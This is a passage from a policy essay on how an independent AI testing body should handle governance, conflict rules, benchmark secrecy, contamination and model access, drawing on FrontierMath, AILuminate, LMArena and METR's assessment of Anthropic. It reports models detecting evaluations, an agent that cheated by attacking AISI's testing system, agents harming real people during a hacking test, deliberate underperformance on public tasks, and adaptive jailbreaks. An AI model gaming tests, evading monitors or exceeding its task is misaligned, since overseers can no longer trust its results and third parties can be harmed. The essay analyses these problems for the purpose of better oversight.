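A board can also lose its public majority through composition drift, in which its rules and seats stay the same but its members move closer to the industry. A public governor might take a consulting job with a developer, or a public seat might stay empty for a year. On a board like FINRA's, two public governors with new industry ties would turn a 12–10 public majority into a 10–12 minority.

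FINRA has a rule for part of this problem. According to its June *Election Notice* (2026), a governor's term ends immediately if a majority of the other governors decide that the person no longer fits the seat's category and that staying would break the board's required balance. The rule relies on governors to act against a colleague. It also wouldn't remove a governor whose change of job left the formal balance intact.

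A narrow definition of "public" can cause the same trouble from the start. InvestmentNews' editorial *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors*, published some years ago, noted that Eileen Murray was a public governor while co-chief executive of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Other public governors sat on the boards of financial companies. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* questioned the public governors' independence and proposed an alternative slate.

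If an AI body banned only ties to developers, its board would still be open to a venture capitalist who had invested in one, or a professor whose laboratory ran on a developer's free computing credits. The definition of independence should also cover investments, research grants and large suppliers. Someone outside the board should check it every year.

Even when public governors hold a real majority, the board's chair may come from industry. Randall (2026), in *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*, reported in July that Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage firm Raymond James, would remain chair of FINRA. A testing body that wants the public to trust its scores would do better to reserve the position for a public governor.

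### A nomination that needs two majorities

Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry also respects, and would require both groups to approve each one. On a board of 12 independent and 10 industry governors, it would work like this:

1. An independent governor retires, leaving 11.
2. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes, say, a retired investigator of air accidents.
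3. The candidate needs votes from at least 6 of the 11 independents and 6 of the 10 industry governors.
4. If both groups approve, the supervising agency can veto the choice, but its consent isn't required.

If all 11 independents and five industry governors vote for the investigator, the investigator still loses, despite having 16 of the 21 votes. The double vote keeps out people whom either group considers hostile or incompetent. It also makes it harder for a president to fill the board with allies, especially since Thomas would give governors staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. The first independents couldn't be chosen this way, so Congress would have to name them or set up a selection committee that included industry and civil-society groups.

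The drawback is that developers can block a capable critic. They could also gain control of the board by rejecting every candidate for three vacant seats, which would turn the 12–10 split into 9–10. Thomas doesn't deal with this case. The simplest remedy would be to keep retiring governors in place until someone replaces them. Letting the supervisor fill empty seats would be quicker, but might tempt a politicised agency to encourage a deadlock.

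Giving companies this much power over appointments is hard to justify in a body that only measures. None of the three crash-testing programmes lets automakers approve the people who govern it. Consumer groups, insurers and scientific societies could cast the second vote instead, which would keep a check on the supervisor without giving the tested companies that power.

### Advice without a vote

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid under federal supervision. Its Reliability and Security Technical Committee, which includes technical experts from the industry, advises the board and can warn it directly about new risks, but the board decides what to do.

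Thomas would copy this for AI. Each developer would name a "safety officer", and the officers would form a standing committee. If several of them noticed that a new training method made models better at recognising when they are being tested, they could tell the board before the published scores became misleading. Thomas also suggests that officers who sign off on evaluations should hold a licence from the body. An officer who lost their job for refusing to sign could then take the licence to another company.

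Power companies and other interested groups have long voted on NERC's draft standards in a separate process, so NERC as a whole doesn't keep its industry at a distance. An AI testing body could adopt the advisory committee without the votes on standards. It would also need outside experts, since a board that hears only from developers may follow their advice simply because it can't judge it. Publishing the committee's advice and the board's responses would let others see how often the two agreed, and why.

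### Why testers hire from developers

Someone who has built frontier models is better at telling whether a failed test reflects the model or the set-up. A model that fails a simulated attack may be unable to carry it out, but it may also be holding back, or the tester may have given it a faulty tool or too little computing time. An engineer who has fixed such problems at a developer will know where to look. Without that experience, a tester could report that a dangerous model is harmless.

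These people are expensive. Thomas assumes $1 million a year for each engineer, roughly five times the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale. According to Nguyen, developers hire all the competent auditors and then ask why there are no credible outside ones.

Security specialists, biologists and statisticians can do much of a testing body's work, though few of them have built a frontier model. Elham Tabassi, a former AI adviser at NIST who also took part in the podcast, wants to turn AI evaluation into a profession of its own. A profession with its own training and careers would give testers an alternative to working for a developer. It would take years to build, so a new body will have to recruit or borrow staff from the companies.

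### Secondments and later job offers

In a secondment, a developer lends an employee to the testing body for a fixed period. The body gets recent knowledge without having to match the employee's pay permanently. Thomas would use secondments to keep rule-drafting committees up to date, and expects permanent staff to become loyal to the organisation itself.

A seconded engineer may be honest and still lean towards the home company. Its managers will decide the engineer's next promotion, and the engineer's shares in it may be worth more than their salary. The engineer may also see the company's way of testing as the sensible one. After the secondment, the engineer takes whatever they learned about the tests back to the company.

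Secondments from AI companies are safest for jobs such as building software, training staff and explaining how a new kind of model works. Seconded engineers shouldn't score models or decide which weaknesses to report. Excluding them only from evaluations of their own company's models wouldn't be enough, because a harsh score for a competitor could also help their company.

Permanent staff can also favor a company they hope to join. The closest evidence comes from credit ratings. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before moving, the analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies' ratings of the same companies would suggest. The study found no such inflation for the other companies they rated, so they weren't simply generous raters.

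In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. A rule that applies only once an examiner has accepted a job would miss the leniency toward those other firms.

The prospect of a better job can also make people stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting. The results mostly fitted the idea that lawyers enforce the law vigorously to show future employers how good they are, although lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

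The difference probably depends on what the next employer wants. A law firm may admire a lawyer who wins difficult cases against its clients. A company hiring the credit analyst who rates it has less reason to reward a low rating. AI testers could resemble either the lawyer or the analyst. Developers want people who can break their models, but a tester can show that skill in a private report to the developer and still describe the model's weaknesses mildly in public.

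### Conflict rules

Disclosure is the easiest protection against conflicts of interest. Staff and governors would list their shares, recent employers, close family members' jobs and any current talks about a new job. Publishing governors' lists would let outsiders check them, while a confidential register may be enough for junior staff. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, though, and readers of a test report can't easily tell how much a declared conflict should lower their trust in the results.

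A strict ban on owning shares in AI developers could exclude the people the body most needs, because many former employees of those companies hold shares or options that they can't sell immediately. The body could instead give new recruits a deadline for selling and keep them from scoring any frontier models until they have sold. Index funds that own a little of every large company are a much smaller concern.

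Recusal means that someone with a conflict takes no part in a decision. American and European law already contain rules of this kind that apply to some AI testers:

- CAISI's federal employees come under a criminal law that bars officials from working on a matter that affects their own or a spouse's finances, with exceptions for small holdings. It also applies if the matter affects an organisation with which they are negotiating a job.
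- Federal ethics rules generally keep an official off matters involving a company that employed the official in the past year, unless the agency gives permission.
- The EU's AI Act requires outside experts who evaluate a general-purpose model for the Commission to be independent of every AI developer. Members of the Act's scientific panel must also publish a declaration of interests.

The American rules would stop an official from evaluating an OpenAI model while discussing a job there, but generally wouldn't prevent the official from taking the job. The rules don't cover private testers such as METR, which have to write their own. A law that relied on private testers could require them to adopt equivalent rules before they are accredited.

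Waiting periods can apply when an evaluator's employee takes a job at a company it tests. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Copying this rule directly would be a mistake in AI testing because there are so few evaluators, and a developer could disqualify a strict one for a year by hiring one of its senior people.

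It would be better to restrict the tester, who could agree not to join a developer for, say, six months after last working on one of its models. The body might have to pay people while they waited. If it employed 100 engineers at $1 million a year each and ten left each year, six months' pay for those ten would cost $5 million, or 5 percent of its engineers' total pay. It could spend less by applying the rule only to those who scored models or decided what to publish.

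## Writing the tests and keeping them secret

Even a body whose staff have no conflicts of interest would need developers' help to write good tests, but a company that helps write a test learns what will be on it.

### From idea to retirement

Before a testing body checks whether an AI model could break into a hospital's computer network, it has to decide that hacking deserves a test more than, say, fraud does. Developers have useful evidence for this decision, since they see how criminals try to misuse their products and what went wrong in internal tests. But they could also steer the body towards dangers that their models already handle well.

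Security specialists can design a realistic network without a developer's help. But only the developer knows which similar exercises were in the model's training data, and therefore which tasks would test memory more than skill. If the developer's engineers write some of the tasks, they will know the solutions before any competitor does.

The body then tries a draft of the test on several models to find tasks that are broken, too easy or impossible. When a model fails a task, its developer can often tell whether the model lacked the skill or a tool failed, but the developer has a reason to report only the faults that lowered its model's score. For example, a company whose model happened to match a mistake in the answer key will probably keep quiet.

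The research group Epoch AI handled this fairly in January 2026. While testing an OpenAI model, it found faults affecting two problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it regraded earlier models' answers to one problem and, for the other, reran every model that had scored above 10 percent on that part of the benchmark.

The next decision is how to score the test. If the hacking test counts only complete break-ins, a model that gets nine-tenths of the way looks as harmless as one that fails immediately. Developers can use internal tests to work out how their models would do under each possible rule, then make a technical argument for the one that suits them.

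The body also has to decide which tasks to publish and which to keep secret. Developers need a few practice tasks to check that their systems work with the testing software, but each extra task published makes it easier to train for the test.

Finally, the body replaces the test when leading models complete nearly all of it. Developers usually see this coming first, because they can try the published tasks on unreleased models. A company that leads on the old test may want to keep it, while one that has trained its models for a different kind of task may want a new test soon.

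### Contamination and tuning to the test

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. It can be accidental, since developers collect text from much of the internet and people post test questions there. Tuning to the test is a broader problem because it can happen even if the developer never trains on the questions. A developer might run the test every week and keep whichever changes to the model raise the score. The score then improves faster than the ability the test is meant to measure.

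A held-out set can reveal both. Suppose a body writes 1,000 questions, publishes 500 chosen at random and keeps the rest secret.

| | Public questions | Held-out questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

Because the body split the questions at random, the two halves should be about equally hard. Luck could easily produce a gap of up to 5 points between halves of this size, so Model A's gap means little. Model B's gap is strong evidence of contamination or tuning. Model A is probably the better model, even though B has the higher public score.

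The gap also gives a rough idea of how many public questions Model B could have memorised. If it always answers memorised questions correctly and gets 70 percent of the others right, then memorising a share *m* of the public questions would give it a public score of *m* + 0.7(1 − *m*). That equals 0.9 when *m* = 2/3, or about 333 of the 500 questions.

Small sets are much less informative. With only 20 questions in each half, a gap of 20 points could be luck.

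In a test of dangerous abilities, a model might instead do worse on the public tasks than on the held-out ones. A developer that wanted to avoid the legal duties that come with a high score could train its model to fail the public tasks.

### FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. The hardest problems could take a specialist days to solve. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that most people expected Epoch to keep the questions fully private and run all the tests itself.

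On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, which the four earlier versions hadn't mentioned. The forum post drew attention to this in January 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3.

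Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore practise on a test that its competitors couldn't see.

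More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and many didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them. In a forum reply, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

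Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. Several people on the forum wanted the promise in writing. Others pointed out that it didn't stop OpenAI from using the problems to compare versions of a model during development. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

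The 50-problem set didn't fully meet that standard. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own the questions in that set as well. Withholding the solutions would stop a model from memorising them, but OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve the problems. Epoch later added a harder section, Tier 4, and kept 20 of its problems from OpenAI entirely.

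In 2026, Epoch compared two OpenAI models' results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with their results on those whose solutions it doesn't have. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the results for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives those for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model and section | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI lacks the solutions |
|---|---|---|
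| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 problems | 50% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |

These figures don't show that OpenAI trained on the problems or tuned its models to them. Both models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, which is the opposite of what contamination would normally produce. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI had seen, but with only 53 held-out problems, luck could explain the gap. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant.

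The Tier 4 results may instead mean that the held-out problems are easier, which could hide some contamination. Epoch could check by testing a competitor's model on both OpenAI's problems and the held-out ones. Suppose the competitor's model scored 10 points lower on OpenAI's problems than on the held-out ones, while OpenAI's model scored 5 points higher. That 15-point difference would need explaining, even though OpenAI's own gap looked small.

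Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also from Epoch, reports that the corrected version released in June dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems, 12 of which Epoch removed. A testing body could catch more of these errors earlier by paying independent experts to solve a random sample of its secret questions before publishing any scores.

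OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark, but Epoch has changed the terms for newer ones. Epoch alone owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. The benchmark consists of problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so there are no solutions to leak, and computer programs check the models' answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that anyone can buy access to these programs, although only OpenAI had done so by the launch. Offering everyone the same terms removes the favouritism, but any developer that buys access can still use the programs to tune its models.

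In September Epoch AI added 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Later models may learn from published solutions, so *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. This is a good way to avoid contamination in mathematics, where a computer can check a new proof. It wouldn't work for a test of whether a chatbot gives safe advice to a suicidal teenager, because people have to decide in advance what counts as safe.

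### AILuminate

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark of harmful chatbot answers, involves developers much more openly. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version. A working group open to anyone chose the types of harm by consensus. Its members included employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia, and one of the paper's three chairs works at Google.

MLCommons chose three outside suppliers from more than 25 candidates to write the test prompts. Their contracts barred them from licensing the same prompts to anyone else. The tested companies could therefore help choose the topics the benchmark covered, such as privacy, without writing the prompts.

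The benchmark has 24,000 prompts, split at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set and supplies the rest on request, under a licence that forbids training on it. It keeps the official set secret, along with some reserve prompts. If a model does much worse when MLCommons adds reserve prompts to the test, its developer may have tuned it to the older ones. Developers can't run the official test whenever they like.

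AI models grade the answers, and MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses, how it trained them and how it combines their verdicts. Otherwise a developer could put copies of the graders inside its chatbot and block every answer that they would mark as harmful. The chatbot would get a perfect score while still giving harmful answers that the graders missed. Using several graders reduces the risk that one company's grader will favour that company's chatbot.

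The graders make mistakes, mostly by marking acceptable answers as harmful. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade. A developer with a bad grade may therefore have a fair complaint, but can't inspect the grader to prove it.

A chatbot earns the top grade, "Excellent", if it gives harmful answers to at most 0.1 percent of the prompts, or 12 of the 12,000. The other grades depend on how it compares with a reference model. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small models with relatively open weights and uses the worse of the two as the reference. If the reference model gave harmful answers to 2 percent of the prompts, a chatbot would need 1 percent or less for "Very Good" and would get "Poor" at 6 percent or more.

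This rule will raise the standard as small models improve, and no committee of developers has to agree each time. But "Good" means only that a chatbot does about as well as a safe small model, so the chatbot may not be safe enough for a school or a clinic.

MLCommons can ban a system permanently for breaking the rules, even by accident. One rule forbids developers from tuning a chatbot to refuse whole topics on the harm list, which would raise its score without making it much safer. MLCommons can also restrict the use of its trademarks and publicly correct false claims. Ghosh and colleagues describe no procedure for appealing a grade or a ban. An independent expert could examine the disputed prompts and answers in confidence, so a developer could challenge a mistake without seeing the hidden test.

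A developer could also record the hidden prompts when MLCommons tests a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, and the paper lists this among the ways the benchmark could fail. Epoch avoided the problem with a DeepSeek model by running it on another company's computers, but that works only for models that outsiders can host. For other models, a testing body needs a contract that forbids recording and a steady supply of new questions in case a developer breaks the contract.

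A fixed list of prompts is an incomplete test, even if it stays secret. AILuminate's hidden prompts imitate ordinary users and people who know a few tricks, but not experts who adjust their attack after each refusal. In an early study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that kept adjusting its prompts, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. A testing body would need to run such attacks alongside its fixed prompts.

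### What reviews of benchmarks have found

The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises a review in which the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, examined about 110 studies. The researchers sort the problems with benchmarks into nine groups, and the way a testing body is organised could fix some of these problems.

Many benchmarks have commercial origins, and companies that use one to impress customers have little reason to look for its faults. A body that doesn't sell AI systems would have more reason to find them. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, and a permanent staff with a budget for new questions would help keep them current.

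Poor documentation is easier still to fix. *BetterBench*, a 2024 study led by Anka Reuel of Stanford University, assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most didn't report the statistical significance of their results, and the results were hard to reproduce. A testing body can refuse to publish a score without a margin of error and a description of the method. The AILuminate paper goes further, with a long checklist of possible failures that also identifies safeguards MLCommons hasn't adopted, such as planting marked text in its prompts to help show whether a developer had trained on them.

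The most serious criticism is that many benchmarks don't measure what they're supposed to, and some have no definition of what that is. A testing body can partly fix this by hiring subject specialists and paying for studies of whether its scores predict what happens in real use. But people disagree about the meaning of terms such as "fair", and the body can't settle that by measuring more carefully. It can only state which definition it used, so that readers who prefer another know what the score leaves out.

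### Rules for developers

FrontierMath and AILuminate suggest that developers can help a great deal with a test without seeing the questions that count. A testing body could use rules like these:

| Step | Developers may | Developers may not |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Submit evidence of misuse and internal test results | Vote on the final list |
| Writing tasks | Explain how their models work and propose practice tasks | Write, see or own the scored tasks |
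| Trial runs | Report faults in practice tasks and software | Decide which faults the body fixes |
| Scoring | Comment publicly on a draft rule | Set the grades or pass mark |
| Splitting the tasks | Receive the same practice set at the same time | Get early or exclusive access |
| Retiring a test | Report that it has become too easy | Decide when to replace it |

Who owns a test matters most when a developer pays for it. OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems, so it had access to them and could withhold them from competitors. A testing body that accepts a developer's money should own everything it writes and publish the contract.

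These rules would exclude some good question writers who work for developers. The body could still use their ideas by putting any task a developer proposes into the practice set. It could then write new scored tasks that test the same ability in a different way.

### Hassabis's second stage

Under Hassabis's plan, the body would consult developers first and write independent held-out tests later. It would update its tests perhaps every three months. The plan starts with more developer participation than these rules would allow.

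A short timetable is a practical reason to consult developers first. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in July that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. A new organisation could hardly hire experts and write a full set of secret tests in a few months, and consulting developers early would help it avoid basic mistakes.

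But Hassabis gives no date for the second stage and names no event that would trigger it. The body might never reach that stage, even if nobody opposed it. Independent tests would cost more than tests written with free help from developers, and the developers would probably pay most of that cost. Staff would also get used to a process that worked smoothly, and updating the tests every three months would leave them little time to build a different one.

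A law or the body's charter could set a timetable for the body to write the scored tasks without developers' involvement, for example 20 percent of them in the first release, half after a year and all after two years. The body would have to set aside part of its budget for this work from the start, because it might never have spare money and staff.

The timetable also needs a penalty that doesn't reward delay. If compulsory testing had to wait until the independent tests were ready, a developer that disliked it would gain from every missed deadline. A better penalty would be for the supervising agency to commission the missing tests from a government laboratory or an independent evaluator and charge the body for them.

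During the changeover, the body should publish separate scores for the tasks that developers helped write and for those they didn't. It would need to check that the two sets were equally hard, perhaps by testing models from companies that hadn't taken part. If developers' models consistently did better on tasks their developers had helped write, the body would have good reason to start the second stage sooner.

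## Supplying models, running the tests and publishing results

A testing body can write its questions without developers' help, but it can't test an unreleased model until the developer supplies it. The developer also knows how to get the best performance from the model, and much of that knowledge is about the software around it. For long tasks, a model needs tools for running commands, searching files and keeping notes, and developers build these tools to suit their own models.

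Suppose a model completes four of ten simulated break-ins with the testers' tools and seven with the developer's. The higher score better reflects what a skilled attacker could achieve, so a tester that refused the developer's help would underestimate the danger. But a developer gains little from making its own model look dangerous, so its engineers could hand over adequate tools and withhold better ones. The body should run the tests with both sets of tools, publish both scores and require the developer to disclose the highest score from its internal tests.

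### What each kind of access shows

| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product responds to ordinary users and known tricks | What the model could do if someone got past its safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | The most dangerous things the model can do | Whether the safeguards would stop an attacker |
| Reasoning text | Whether the model planned to cheat or suspected a test | Anything the model doesn't write down |
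| Internal data and staff | How the company uses the model and whether it follows its own policy | Whatever the company leaves out |

Testers often learn most when they can test a model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose the public version of a chatbot gives useful help with 3 of 100 requests about biological weapons. The model may be weak at biology, or it may be strong at biology and have good safeguards. If the version without safeguards helps with 60 of the same requests, the safeguards are blocking nearly all of this help, and a criminal who got past them could get useful answers to most of the requests.

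Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning text, together with a log of the model's actions, can reveal behaviour that a score doesn't show. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. A score would have shown only an ordinary failure, but the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system.

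A model can also misbehave without writing down what it intends. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help the institute's monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers can show testers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, so the two sides should agree before testing starts on which version testers will see.

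Internal records and staff are the hardest things for an outsider to get access to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It believes evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is sensible, but Anthropic still chose the evaluators itself.

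METR (2026) protects what developers share by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, including whose it is, and they discuss it under a codename. This probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but it leaves fewer colleagues who can question the work.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluators' results useful now that leading companies have promised them access. If a company picks 50 records of its model's behaviour for an evaluator to read, the evaluator has access but learns little about the other records. The evaluator would get evidence about the full set by drawing the 50 records from it at random instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. A testing body could use a similar scale to tell readers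 how much checking supports each result.

### The best of 27 variants

A developer that supplies many versions of a model can get an inflated score without changing the test. Chatbot Arena, a website that started in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. A statistical method then turns the votes into scores.

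*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that companies could test unreleased variants privately and never publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the site and Google had 10. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

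Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each score contains some luck, because a different set of voters would have produced a slightly different number. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of *N* scores will on average exceed the true one by these amounts:

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
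|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors |

A single variant has about a 2 percent chance of scoring two standard errors too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does is about 46 percent.

The researchers tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if they are the usual 95 percent margins. With a standard error of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high.

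LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the site's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants. It also objects to a simulation in the paper, because the simulation's results depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. That objection is fair. The paper is also inconsistent about the simulated gain, giving it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

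LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, because more votes make the standard error smaller. LMArena added that the gain shrinks to nothing as new users vote on the released model. It shrinks gradually, however. If the site pools old and new votes, a score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be nearly 7 points too high after another 2,000.

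The two sides also disagree about variants that differ from each other. LMArena thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will instead find the model that best suits Arena voters. When they tested two different versions of a larger Aya model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, though they disclosed this and it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

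The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply had missed the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models and disclose only the best. A policy LMArena adopted in May 2025 addressed part of this problem. If a developer tests more than ten variants at once, the site marks the released model's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. Developers can still test several variants and get the results privately, along with up to 20 percent of the votes.

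In a safety test, the same selection would make a model look safer than it is. A developer could submit 27 versions, release the one with the fewest harmful answers and quote its score. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. A testing body could allow more practice runs than that if it ran the official test only once, with new questions, and published the number of versions the developer had already tried.

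The body also has to check that the model it tested is the one the developer releases. In April 2025, Meta got a high score on the Arena with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. Euro NCAP inspects cars for prototype parts for the same reason. The body could keep a digital fingerprint of the tested model's files and compare it with a fingerprint of the released model's files, though the developer would have to let it inspect both.

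### Volkswagen and models that suspect a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to detect emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the difference by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads. US regulators publicly accused the company in 2015.

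AI models can also notice signs that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answers it expects evaluators to want.

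The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because its engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, while a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. A model may also suspect that it's being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96 percent figure isn't a rate of cheating.

When a model suspects a test in most runs, testers have very little to compare. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of 500 runs, only 20 runs remain without suspicion. If it would misbehave in 5 percent of such runs, there is a 36 percent chance that testers will see no misbehaviour in any of the 20. Those 20 runs may also be unusual, since something about them failed to raise the model's suspicion.

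The tester should therefore decide the conditions of a test and keep them from the developer, which might otherwise train the model on similar situations. But the tester needs the developer's help to make the conditions realistic. AIAIAI.FYI advises software builders to give models realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. The developer has the best examples of both from real use, and could supply a large collection with personal information removed. The tester could then choose from it in secret.

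A developer could also train a model to stop mentioning that it suspects a test. The 96 percent figure would then fall even if the model recognised tests as often as before. Testers need to know whether a developer has done this, and should compare the model with earlier versions. Like the emissions researchers, they should also look at behaviour outside the laboratory, for example in a random sample of the model's work after release.

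Realistic tests can be dangerous. In a hacking evaluation that AISI reported in August 2026, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed evaluations, and by 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests. These precautions were necessary, but limiting a model's contact with the outside world may make it easier for the model to recognise a test.

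Developers can reasonably ask for strict security when a tester handles their unreleased models. But they shouldn't be able to use that request to decide how the models are tested, because a very restricted environment may make a model look less capable. If security rules remove something a real attacker would have, such as internet access, the published result should include this limitation.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

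Developers often see an evaluator's report before the public does. They may find a mistake in it or a detail that would help criminals or competitors, but they may also dislike the conclusion. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how hard it is to protect secrets without weakening the findings.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

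METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast instead. The public can check some of the benchmark analysis behind this estimate, but not most of what persuaded METR.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended heavily on it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its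 judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic didn't stop METR from criticising it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

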